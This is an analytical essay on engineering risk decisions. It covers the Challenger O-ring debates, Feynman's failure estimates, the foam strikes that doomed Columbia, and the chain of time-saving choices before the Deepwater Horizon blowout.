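Edward Tufte, an expert on data visualization, blamed the engineers' charts in *Visual Explanations* (1997). He argued that they should have plotted damage against temperature for every flight, and that with such a chart "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Tufte scored each flight by the amount and severity of its damage, giving 51-C an 11 and 61-A only a 4. He also thought the engineers had invited the comparison with 61-A by stressing soot instead of erosion.

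Boisjoly co-wrote the reply to Tufte, so he was defending his own work. Its best argument is that the engineers did not have the data for Tufte's chart. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperature at each launch, among other data, but received none of it. Even with those figures, someone would have had to calculate the rings' temperatures from the weather over the preceding days. When 51-C launched, the air was 64°F but the rings were only 53°F. A chart of launch-time air temperatures, drawn the evening before Challenger's launch, would have plotted 51-C, the worst flight, 11 degrees too warm, which could have made the engineers' case look weaker.

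Robison and colleagues also argue that Tufte misunderstood the engineers' main fear, which was that a cold ring would not seal at all. Gas can erode a ring that has already sealed, but soot behind the primary ring was direct evidence of a failure to seal. Concentrating on erosion would therefore have played down what worried the engineers most. Robison and colleagues admit that two flights do not normally support a strong conclusion, but think that they were enough for engineers whose rule was to avoid unusual risks. That seems right, especially since the bench test gave a physical reason to expect the trend.

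Other parts of the reply are weaker. It says Tufte mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, but the Commission's table labels them all as joint temperatures. It also says the engineers argued in August 1985 that no shuttle should fly until Thiokol had fixed the seals, and that they lost the argument. But the Commission describes an August briefing at which managers from Thiokol and NASA themselves concluded that it was safe to keep flying. Ebeling did want to stop shipping motors, but when the Commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

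Tufte was right that the undamaged flights were the missing evidence, but he was too confident about the effect the chart would have had. Thiokol's managers could have accepted that damage was more common in the cold and still argued that the joint would tolerate it, since every flight on the chart had returned safely. The chart might still have helped Lund, who had been looking for proof.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

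The managers also relied on a margin for erosion. Thiokol's mathematical model put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and tests had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. But as Mulloy told the Commission, the model's limit held only if the primary ring sealed. The model therefore did not apply to a ring that was too cold to seal.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman argued that the model was a poor guide even to ordinary erosion. Its formula came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and some of the measurements were twice what the curve predicted. He also attacked the claim that the erosion on 51-C, which had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed, showed "a safety factor of three." If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal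 load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor, because the designers did not expect the beam to crack.

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

The higher estimates had some basis in experience. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rocket flights failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. With special care, the rate might fall below 1 in 100, though probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk.

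NASA officials objected that Ullian's figures came from rockets without crews. Because the shuttle carried people, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also pointed out that they rejected Ullian's use of history while relying on NASA's own history of success.

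The shuttle's safety record could not support the managers' figure. Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been about 79%.

Engineers disagreed about the risk with one another as well as with managers. Management put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Since a mission took about 500 seconds, he put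 the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

The shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two of those flights, or about 1 in 68, killed their crews. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to determine the true rate precisely, and the rate changed as NASA redesigned the boosters and other parts. Columbia was also lost because of foam, which Ullian's count of rocket failures did not cover. Still, the engineers' estimate was about the right size, while management's was too low by a factor of roughly a thousand.

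### Objecting without a number

Boisjoly had good reason not to put a number on his concern. Even with all the flight data, statisticians later could not say whether the risk was nearer 1% or 10% without guessing how often a backup O-ring would fail.

Demanding numbers in such a case favours whoever already has a number, even one as poorly founded as 1 in 100,000. Mulloy or Hardy could instead have asked the engineers whether they thought the cold added more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew, which Boisjoly could have answered without a regression.

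## How known faults came to be accepted at NASA

The engineers who objected on the teleconference were also arguing against their own company's past decisions. By January 1986, Thiokol and NASA had been finding damaged O-rings on returning boosters for more than four years, and each time they had agreed to keep flying.

Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" describes how a group comes to accept a known fault. A flight produces a result that the design was not supposed to allow. Engineers analyse it and conclude that the system can tolerate it. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the analysis. People then treat that amount of damage as normal, and only something worse alarms them. When that happens, they repeat the process from a lower standard. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan points out that engineers could not observe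 the O-rings in flight. They learned what had gone wrong only after a shuttle came back, and their fixes seemed to work because the shuttles kept coming back.

### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Engineers found the fault before the shuttle flew. In 1977, Thiokol tested a booster casing by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal parts of each joint bent away from each other, which loosened the O-rings at the moment they had to seal. The designers had expected the pressure to push the parts together. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol reported the result to NASA's Marshall center but did not believe it would cause significant problems, and scheduled no more tests to check.

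Some of Marshall's engineers were much more worried. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos that John Miller, the head of Marshall's solid rocket motor branch, signed and sent to his superior. The first, in January 1978, warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", and a copy went to Hardy, who then managed the booster project. The Commission found no reply to either memo. Ray also consulted two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one said that the gap was larger than any in their experience and that NASA should consider a different kind of seal. At this stage NASA's engineers were criticizing the joint and Thiokol was defending it, the reverse of the argument in 1986.

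In November 1980, NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", which meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the backup ring would seal if the primary failed after the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall changed the classification to "Criticality 1" in December 1982, so the joint no longer counted as having a backup. The programme's rules required most systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed it in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. He told the Commission that people in the programme had thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things".

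Hardy, Mulloy and Lovingood still believed that the backup would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Neither the critical items list nor the waiver included this qualification. NASA had therefore formally accepted a danger that the managers in charge of the boosters thought was remote, and those managers continued to count on the backup when they judged later damage.

### How erosion became an expected result

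The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest found in any field joint before the Challenger disaster. Nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

Two more primary rings eroded in February 1984, and this time Thiokol filed a report. Marshall relied on the 0.090-inch limit from Thiokol's model to conclude that the problem did not rule out future launches, and headquarters approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. Because of the calculation, erosion below 0.090 inches, previously a sign that the design was not working, now counted as a sign that the analysis was right.

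In April 1984, NASA's deputy administrator, Hans Mark, ordered a formal review of how the joints were sealed. Thiokol sent a plan that May but did not give its final answer until a briefing in August 1985. The shuttle flew nine times between Mark's order and that briefing.

One suspected cause of the ring damage was NASA's own leak test. As technicians raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damaged rings there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Mulloy agreed that the test could be causing his main problem and that this concerned him. He also had a reason to keep the higher pressure, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing at all.

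After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol told Marshall for the first time that low temperature made leaks more likely. It still called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review at Marshall. The version that reached headquarters was one page long, did not mention temperature, and justified flying partly by "redundancy", which NASA had officially ruled out more than two years earlier.

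### The limit that failed

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup O-ring had also eroded, but it had held. In response, Mulloy imposed the launch constraint that he later waived six times.

NASA and Thiokol decided that the O-ring had been faulty from the start and that a leak test at 100 psi had failed to reveal it. Testing at 200 psi would catch such rings in future, and the field joints were already tested at that pressure. This was a reasonable explanation of one failure, but Ride suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, it was at least suspect for the field joints too. When managers briefed headquarters in July, they did not mention that the erosion far exceeded what their model allowed.

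Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint stayed in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had sufficient reason to think it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required checking at each readiness review that the latest damage was still within NASA's experience. Each damaged O-ring that came back added to the range of damage NASA had seen, so this check would rarely stop a launch.

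The engineers closest to the rings were becoming more worried. In July, Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. In October, Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that others at the company kept delaying the team trying to fix the seals. Yet in December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had fixed it. When asked why, Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said the closure was a mistake and the reason the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

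### Foam on the shuttle's tank

NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, but it was already tolerating another fault. Pieces of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's large external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. The original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris, and parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to treat the strikes as routine. After the first flight in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the launch if they had known how much debris to expect. Over the life of the programme, orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents in their tiles per flight.

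The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts joining the tank to the orbiter. NASA normally recorded such a loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch.

| Launch | Foam lost | What NASA decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 × 12 inches from the ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, with no correction of the cause |
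| June 1992 | 26 × 10 inches from the ramp | One office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another said the foam loss was not a safety issue |
| April 1993 | Pieces from other parts of the tank | Called the debris "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | 12 × 5 × 4 inches from the ramp | Did not record an anomaly, and asked for an explanation by a date after the next launch |

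The foam lost in October 2002 dented one of the boosters. At the readiness review for the next flight, the manager of the tank project argued that it was safe to fly because the ramp's design had not changed, experienced workers had applied the foam, and no foam strike had caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. The design had actually changed. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would keep its foam. The Board counted earlier losses, including two that NASA had missed, and found that the ramp had lost foam on about 10% of the flights with pictures good enough to tell.

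The managers approved the flight and then postponed the deadline for explaining the loss until after Columbia's mission. Linda Ham, who attended the review, later chaired the team managing that mission. Five days after Columbia's launch, she wrote in an email that the argument for flying "was lousy then and still is".

### The countdown to Node 2

In 2001, the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA was trying to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress. NASA promised to launch a section of the station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. By late summer 2002, meeting that date required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December the schedule had no slack, and the programme's managers expected to be one or two months late.

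Senior managers told the Board that there was no undue schedule pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Board believed the workforce. If NASA had recorded the October foam loss as an anomaly, it would have had to resolve the problem before the next launch, which was due to bring home a station crew close to its 180-day limit in orbit. The Board concluded that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam.

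That is an inference from timing, and the schedule cannot be the whole explanation. Earlier in 2002, NASA had grounded the fleet over cracks in the pipes feeding the engines, which took up much of the time in the same schedule. Managers were willing to lose time over a fault they thought could destroy a shuttle, but by then they thought of foam as a repair problem.

### Asking for pictures of the wing

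Foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. Analysts found the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. They had never seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent, so their chairman asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. On 21 January, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran the shuttle, passed on a similar request from employees assessing the damage. The same day, the damage assessment team asked Rodney Rocha, its NASA co-chair, to request pictures through the engineering department. Rocha emailed to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for help from another agency.

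Hale contacted the Department of Defense on the morning of 22 January, and the military began planning to take pictures. When Ham heard, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They all said no, but she did not ask the team that was analysing the strike. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Some engineers took this as a refusal of their own request, although Ham later said she had not known that they wanted pictures.

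A manager at United Space Alliance told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Board asked team members what this meant, most shrugged. To justify the pictures, the team had to show that the damage might be serious, and it needed the pictures to show that. Rocha wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible", but showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

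Without pictures, the engineers used a computer model called Crater, which researchers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted that the foam would have gone right through the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage and did not account for the tiles' tougher bottom layer. They concluded that their analysis did not show a threat to the crew, while stressing how uncertain it was. On 24 January, another manager summarised their work for Ham's team without their charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but nobody asked a technical question. Ham therefore did not dismiss a formal finding of danger, but she had helped to stop the engineers from getting the evidence that might have produced one.

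Ham's strongest reason for not wanting pictures was that, as she told a meeting on 21 January, there was not much anyone could do about damage in orbit. But the Board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. If there was a 1% chance that the damage was fatal and a 20% chance that pictures would then lead to a successful rescue, asking for them would have given a 0.2% chance of saving the crew, twice the 0.1% threshold in the earlier example. Taking them would have used some time meant for experiments and some of the military's effort. Nobody at NASA or its contractors tried to find out how good the pictures would be or what taking them would require.

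### How alike the two disasters were

Ride, who also served on the Columbia Board, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the evidence. The Board concluded that the histories of the O-rings and the foam had followed identical paths. It found that in both cases managers had asked engineers to prove that the situation was unsafe, and engineers who still had doubts stayed silent when a senior manager asked for comments.

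"Identical" overstates the similarity between Challenger and Columbia. The Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers had written about the seals. NASA had also budgeted for replacing tiles from the beginning, so foam damage looked like ordinary maintenance, which burnt seals never did. The comparison was also not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she took part in the investigation and the Board's chapter on the two disasters relies on her book. But the evidence that managers demanded proof of danger comes from emails and interviews about Columbia, and it would be convincing without her theory.

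### Why a lucky escape is reassuring

Two case histories cannot show whether people generally become bolder after a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In their first experiment, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission had failed.

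In the second set of experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same information about the chance of failure, but also gave some of them a paragraph describing a near miss. Those who read it were more likely to take the risk, apparently because they felt safer. The choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a real launch decision.

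It is not always a mistake to feel safer after a safe flight, since survival is some evidence that a fault is harmless. It depends on what else the flight revealed. Suppose that a newly found fault is equally likely to be dangerous or nearly harmless. If it is dangerous, each flight has a 10% chance of disaster and a 30% chance of a near miss. If it is nearly harmless, those chances are 0.1% and 3%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results after one flight:

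| What people know about the flight | Chance that the fault is dangerous | Risk of disaster on the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 5.1% |
| It returned safely | 47% | 4.8% |
| It returned with no sign of trouble | 38% | 3.9% |
| It returned after a near miss | 91% | 9.1% |

Someone who knows only that the shuttle came back from a flight should become slightly less worried, but if they also know that only the backup ring prevented a disaster, they should become much more worried. NASA knew this about the nozzle joint in June 1985, but in its readiness reviews it kept going back to the fact that the shuttle had returned.

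### Which accepted faults are dangerous?

Every complicated machine in use has known faults, and NASA expected many on each shuttle flight. Feynman compared flying with eroded O-rings to Russian roulette. The Board objected that this comparison is possible only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the gun may be loaded. Unless we can say in advance which faults people are wrong to accept, "normalization of deviance" just means accepting a fault that later killed someone.

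The records suggest three warning signs that managers could have looked for at the time. One is damage that exceeds the limit used to justify flying, as the nozzle ring's did. Another is a justification that relies on something the organisation has officially ruled out, such as the backup ring. A third is a fault that nobody can explain, with a deadline for explaining it that keeps moving past the next flight, as happened with the foam in 2002. By these standards, the O-rings should have worried managers by July 1985 and the foam by October 2002.

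But I chose these signs knowing how both stories ended, and anyone using them would also have raised the alarm about faults that never caused a disaster. In 1997, small pieces of foam from another part of the tank left 308 marks on Columbia, damage that NASA classed as outside its experience. The shuttle flew nine more missions while engineers tried fixes, some of them based on a misunderstanding of the cause. NASA then closed the problem, although shedding had only fallen back to its usual level. That foam never destroyed a shuttle, which may mean that it was harmless or that NASA was lucky. Measuring how often these signs give false alarms would require checking them against all the other faults that NASA accepted, which neither inquiry did.

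## How time-saving decisions added up on the Deepwater Horizon

NASA's managers had years to get used to faults that recurred flight after flight, but those working on the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico made most of the important decisions within two weeks in April 2010, and each concerned a different part of the job. BP designed the well from an office in Houston. It hired Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, to drill the well, and Halliburton to cement it. Only seven of the 126 people on the rig on 20 April worked for BP.

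The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama set up, described these decisions in *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of its January 2011 report. The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, gave more detail in the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). Both accounts rely heavily on emails between engineers on shore. There is less evidence from the rig, because some of the men who made the last decisions died there and part of the drilling data sank with it.

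### How to close a deep well

Drillers keep oil and gas out of a well by filling it with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well, which can lead to a blowout. If the mud is too heavy, it cracks the rock and drains away. The crew lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement down the inside so that it flows out at the bottom and back up around the outside. Once the cement sets, it should seal the gap between the pipe and the rock. At Macondo this happened more than three miles below the rig, so nobody could see whether the cement had sealed the gap.

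After drilling, the crew closes the well temporarily so that a cheaper rig can prepare it for production later. They test the seal, replace some of the mud with seawater and set a second cement plug higher up. Then they remove the riser (the wide pipe between the well and the rig) and the blowout preventer (a stack of valves on the seabed that can shut the well in an emergency). Replacing the mud is dangerous because the mud holds back the oil, and from then on the cement has to do it.

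On 9 April, drilling mud cracked the rock near the bottom of the Macondo well and leaked away. The engineers calculated that they needed mud of about 14.0 pounds per gallon to hold back the oil and that the rock would give way at about 14.5, which left little room for error. BP stopped drilling about 2,000 feet short of its target.

BP had told the regulator that drilling would take 100 days. By 20 April, two rigs had spent about 113 days at the well, not counting a gap of nearly three months after a hurricane damaged the first. Repeated mud leaks had cost more than $13 million in materials and rig time. The Deepwater Horizon cost BP about $1 million a day, or roughly $40,000 an hour.

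### Protecting the rock at the expense of the seal

For the final casing, BP had to choose between a long string, which runs from the seabed to the bottom of the well, and a liner, which hangs from the casing above it. A liner is easier to cement and has an extra mechanical seal. When early computer models suggested that Halliburton could not reliably cement a long string, BP's engineers switched to a liner. An in-house expert then corrected some of the models' inputs, the results improved, and the engineers switched back to the long string.

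The long string would save BP $7 million to $10 million later. It also had fewer seals that might leak over the life of the well, and it avoided a closed space where pressure could build up. Such a buildup had wrecked another BP well in 1999. Senior managers formally reviewed and approved the choice. The National Commission could not tell whether the long string contributed directly to the blowout, but it made the cementing harder.

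The engineers then focused on not cracking the rock again. To keep the pressure down, BP used only about 60 barrels of cement, had the crew pump it slowly and lightened it with nitrogen bubbles. The crew also circulated only about 350 barrels of mud to clean the well beforehand, when a full flush would have taken 2,760 barrels and perhaps twelve hours. These choices lowered the risk of cracking the rock but raised the risk that the cement would leave a gap. They were mainly trade-offs between those two physical risks, even when they also saved time.

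BP's internal rules required cement to reach at least 100 feet above the oil and gas if engineers planned to check it with sound-based instruments, and 1,000 feet if they did not. The Macondo team planned for about 500 feet, the regulator's minimum, and did not run the check. That height would have been more than enough under BP's rules with a planned check, but it was only about half of what they required without one.

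### Six centralizers or 21

If the casing leans to one side of the hole, cement flows up the wider gap and can leave a channel of mud in the narrower one. Centralizers prevent this, and BP's September 2009 plan called for at least 16. At the end of March, Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, learned that the supplier had only six of the type BP preferred, which screw into the casing. The supplier could have made more in time, but Morel did not ask it to.

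On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's engineer, ran his model with new measurements of the hole and found that six centralizers would probably leave channels. John Guide, who managed the rig's operations from Houston, was out of the office, so Gregg Walz, who led the drilling engineers, asked Guide's boss, David Sims, for permission to order more. BP ordered 15, the most that one helicopter could carry, to add to the six on the rig. Gagliano's model predicted less channelling with 21 centralizers than with ten.

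The new centralizers slid onto the outside of the casing, with separate collars to hold them in place. Guide distrusted this design because a loose piece could jam the casing partway down the well. He wrote to Walz that he was "very concerned" about adding 45 pieces of equipment at the last minute, and that "it will take 10 hrs to install them". Sims and Walz accepted his decision to go back to six. In its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* of September 2010, BP said the team had "erroneously believed" the supplier had sent the wrong kind. BP witnesses still disagreed afterwards about whether it had.

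Brett Cocales, another BP engineer, disagreed with Morel's view that the hole was straight enough to do without more centralizers. "But, who cares, it's done, end of story," he wrote, adding that they would probably be fine. He went on to say that he would rather have to repair the cement than get the casing stuck, so "Guide is right on the risk/reward equation". The chief counsel's team found that neither BP's engineers nor Halliburton seems to have considered that poor centralization might make a blowout more likely. Both thought the worst outcome would be a repair, in which the crew punches holes in the casing and forces in more cement.

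That mistake greatly changes the answer. Ten hours of rig time cost about $400,000. If a repair took three days and cost $3 million, the extra centralizers would be worth the ten hours only if they cut the chance of a repair by more than about 13 percentage points. But BP ended up paying tens of billions of dollars for the blowout. If the loss is $20 billion, the centralizers are worth the ten hours even if they cut the chance of a blowout by only 1 in 50,000. The risk of jammed casing, which Guide feared, would raise both thresholds, but the first would still be far higher than the second.

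BP did not tell Halliburton that it had gone back to six centralizers. Gagliano heard from a colleague on the rig, ran the model again and got a warning of "SEVERE" gas flow. He attached the result to an email at 9 p.m. on 18 April and discussed the danger of channels with Walz the next morning, but BP went ahead. The model had flaws, including a wrong figure for the reservoir's pressure, and investigators never established whether the missing centralizers mattered. This was the closest anyone at Macondo came to overruling an engineer outright, but Guide ranked well below BP's senior executives.

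### Tests that nobody waited for

Halliburton pressed BP about the centralizers but was much less open about problems with its own cement. Foam cement works only if the nitrogen bubbles stay small and separate until the cement sets. Halliburton's laboratory ran two stability tests in February, and the foam failed both. In March, Gagliano sent BP one of the results attached to an email that did not mention the failure, and nobody at BP seems to have noticed it. The foam failed again in mid-April.

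The laboratory then doubled the time it spent preparing the mixture and began another test at about 2 a.m. on 18 April. The test normally took 48 hours, and the crew finished pumping the cement at 12:40 a.m. on 20 April, probably more than an hour before the result was ready. This time the foam arguably passed, but BP did not learn the result until six days after the blowout. Its engineers had known that the testing was running late but had not insisted on seeing a result before the crew pumped the cement.

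Chevron later tested the cement for the National Commission, and its results strongly suggested that the foamed cement was unstable. The plan called for ordinary cement inside the bottom of the casing. Any foamed cement that ended up there by mistake would have been too weak to withstand the pressure test that followed, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012).

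BP could still have inspected the finished cement. A crew from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, was on the rig with sound-based instruments for the job. BP's engineers had decided to use them only if fluid leaked into the rock during cementing. None did, so BP sent the crew home on the morning of 20 April. The inspection would have cost about $128,000 and taken about eight hours of rig time.

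The absence of a leak meant that the cement had not drained into the rock, but it was little evidence of where the cement had gone or whether it would set properly. Even so, the inspection might not have prevented the disaster. Cement can take more than 48 hours to harden fully, and the instruments could not reach the very bottom of the casing, through which the oil and gas probably came. Many companies leave this inspection until later. But BP's investigators agreed with the National Commission that, after so many difficulties, the team should have done the inspection or found another way to check the cement.

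### Removing the mud before setting the plug

In the eight days before the blowout, BP repeatedly changed its plan for closing the well. On 14 April the plan was to set the upper plug while the heavy mud was still in place. By 20 April the crew was to replace the mud with seawater down to 3,300 feet below the seabed before setting the plug. Removing that much mud would lower the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 pounds per square inch. The blowout preventer had to stay open during the work, so only the new cement would separate the reservoir from the rig.

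BP's engineers chose this order partly so that they could set the cement plug in seawater, because mud can contaminate it. They also wanted to wait until the end to install the metal sleeve that locks the casing in place, to avoid damaging the sleeve. They needed space below it to hang 3,000 feet of pipe, whose weight would push the sleeve into position. BP's specialist had recommended heavier pipe, which would have needed only about 1,300 feet. Federal rules normally required the plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed, but an official at the regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), approved the exception in less than 90 minutes. BP's supervisors on the rig first saw the final plan at 10:43 that morning.

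### The pressure test that failed

The crew now had to rely on the negative pressure test to tell whether the cement had sealed the well. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to what it will be without the mud, closes the well and watches the pressure. It stays at zero if the cement is sound and rises if something is leaking in.

The crew started the test at 5 p.m. At first they could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 266 psi, and it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They tightened a leaking seal in the blowout preventer and tried again. The pressure fell to zero and then climbed to at least 773 psi. On the third attempt it fell to zero and then climbed to 1,400 psi.

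BP's two supervisors, Bob Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, later said that Jason Anderson of Transocean had put this down to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the closed seal pressed on it and raised the pressure below. A BP trainee remembered the same explanation. Anderson died in the explosion and could not give his own account, and the supervisors had an interest in sharing the blame. The explanation was wrong. The National Commission concluded that only a leak into the well could have produced the reading.

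Vidrine insisted on another test, this time using a separate pipe called the kill line, which should have shown the same pressure as the drill pipe. Nothing flowed from the kill line for half an hour, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Nobody seems to have explained the difference, but they declared the test a success at 8 p.m. The National Academies concluded that going ahead despite these repeated warnings triggered the accident.

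The material BP used to keep the mud and seawater apart may have blocked the kill line and spoiled the only test of the bottom cement. It was leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, and nobody on the rig had used it in this way before. BP chose it because, once it had been through the well, the company could legally dump it at sea instead of disposing of it on shore as hazardous waste.

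The crew had little help interpreting the readings. MMS did not require the test, and neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for it or had trained people to read the results. BP had not told the crew how difficult the cementing had been. Executives from both companies were touring the rig that day and passed through the crowded control room during the test. At least one visitor could see that the crew was having a "little bit of a problem", but the tour moved on.

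Workers on the rig had stop-work authority, but nobody used it to challenge the test result. To do so, they would have had to believe that the well was unsafe. At about 9:30 p.m. the crew turned off the pumps to investigate another odd difference in pressure, but they did not close the well. About ten minutes later, mud was spewing onto the rig floor, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

Four months earlier, Transocean had a very similar near miss on one of its North Sea rigs. A barrier passed a negative pressure test and then failed while the crew was replacing mud with seawater, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation about the incident and sent a warning to some of its North Sea rigs, but by its own account neither reached the Deepwater Horizon.

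### Nine decisions that increased the risk

The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased risk while potentially saving time. It judged that each had a less risky alternative.

| What the companies did | Less risky alternative | Saved time? | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted only six centralizers | Wait for more of the preferred type | Yes | BP on shore |
| Pumped foam cement without a good test result in hand | Wait for the result or change the recipe | Yes | Halliburton on shore, perhaps with BP |
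| Sent the inspection crew home | Inspect the cement | Yes | BP on shore |
| Used leftover material to separate mud and seawater | Use a fluid designed for the job | Yes | BP on shore |
| Planned to remove mud from the riser before setting the upper plug | Set the plug first | Unclear | BP on shore |
| Planned to set the plug 3,000 feet down in seawater | Set it higher up or in mud | Unclear | BP on shore, with MMS approval |
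| Added no other physical barrier | Install one before removing the mud | Yes | BP on shore |
| Accepted the negative pressure test | Investigate the readings further | Yes | BP on the rig, perhaps with Transocean |
| Bypassed the monitored mud tanks and did other jobs while removing mud | Keep the flow measurable and do one job at a time | Yes | Transocean on the rig, perhaps with BP |

Seven of the nine decisions saved time, but that proportion is not evidence that saving time was the motive, because the Commission was looking for decisions that might have saved time. It did not list the sacrifices BP made for safety, such as abandoning the last 2,000 feet of the well.

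The Commission said it could not tell whether anyone had consciously taken a greater risk to save money. But a congressional committee, quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions that increased the risk of a blowout*, wrote that BP "repeatedly chose risky procedures in order to reduce costs and save time". The emails suggest that the decisions were less deliberate. Guide counted the ten hours, but he also had a technical objection that his colleagues took seriously. BP classed time spent repairing cement as "nonproductive" and expected employees to minimise it. That could have made people readier to believe that the cement was good, even if they never weighed the savings against the risk to lives.

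### Nobody had the job of adding up the risk

Most of these decisions were defensible on their own, though it is hard to defend pumping cement that had failed its tests or accepting a reading of 1,400 psi. Suppose that a disaster requires four safeguards to fail: the cement, the pressure test, the crew's monitoring and the blowout preventer. If each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all four fail together once in 10,000 wells. Now suppose that four decisions each double the chance that a different safeguard fails. Any one of them alone raises the risk to 1 in 5,000, which may seem tolerable to someone reviewing only that decision, but together they raise it sixteenfold, to 1 in 625.

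The safeguards depended on each other, which made things worse. Before the cementing, the crew noticed that mud was circulating at a suspiciously low pressure. Morel and other engineers were comfortable going ahead because later tests would check the cement. When the later test gave a bad result, the crew members reading it trusted the cement and assumed from the start that the well could not be leaking.

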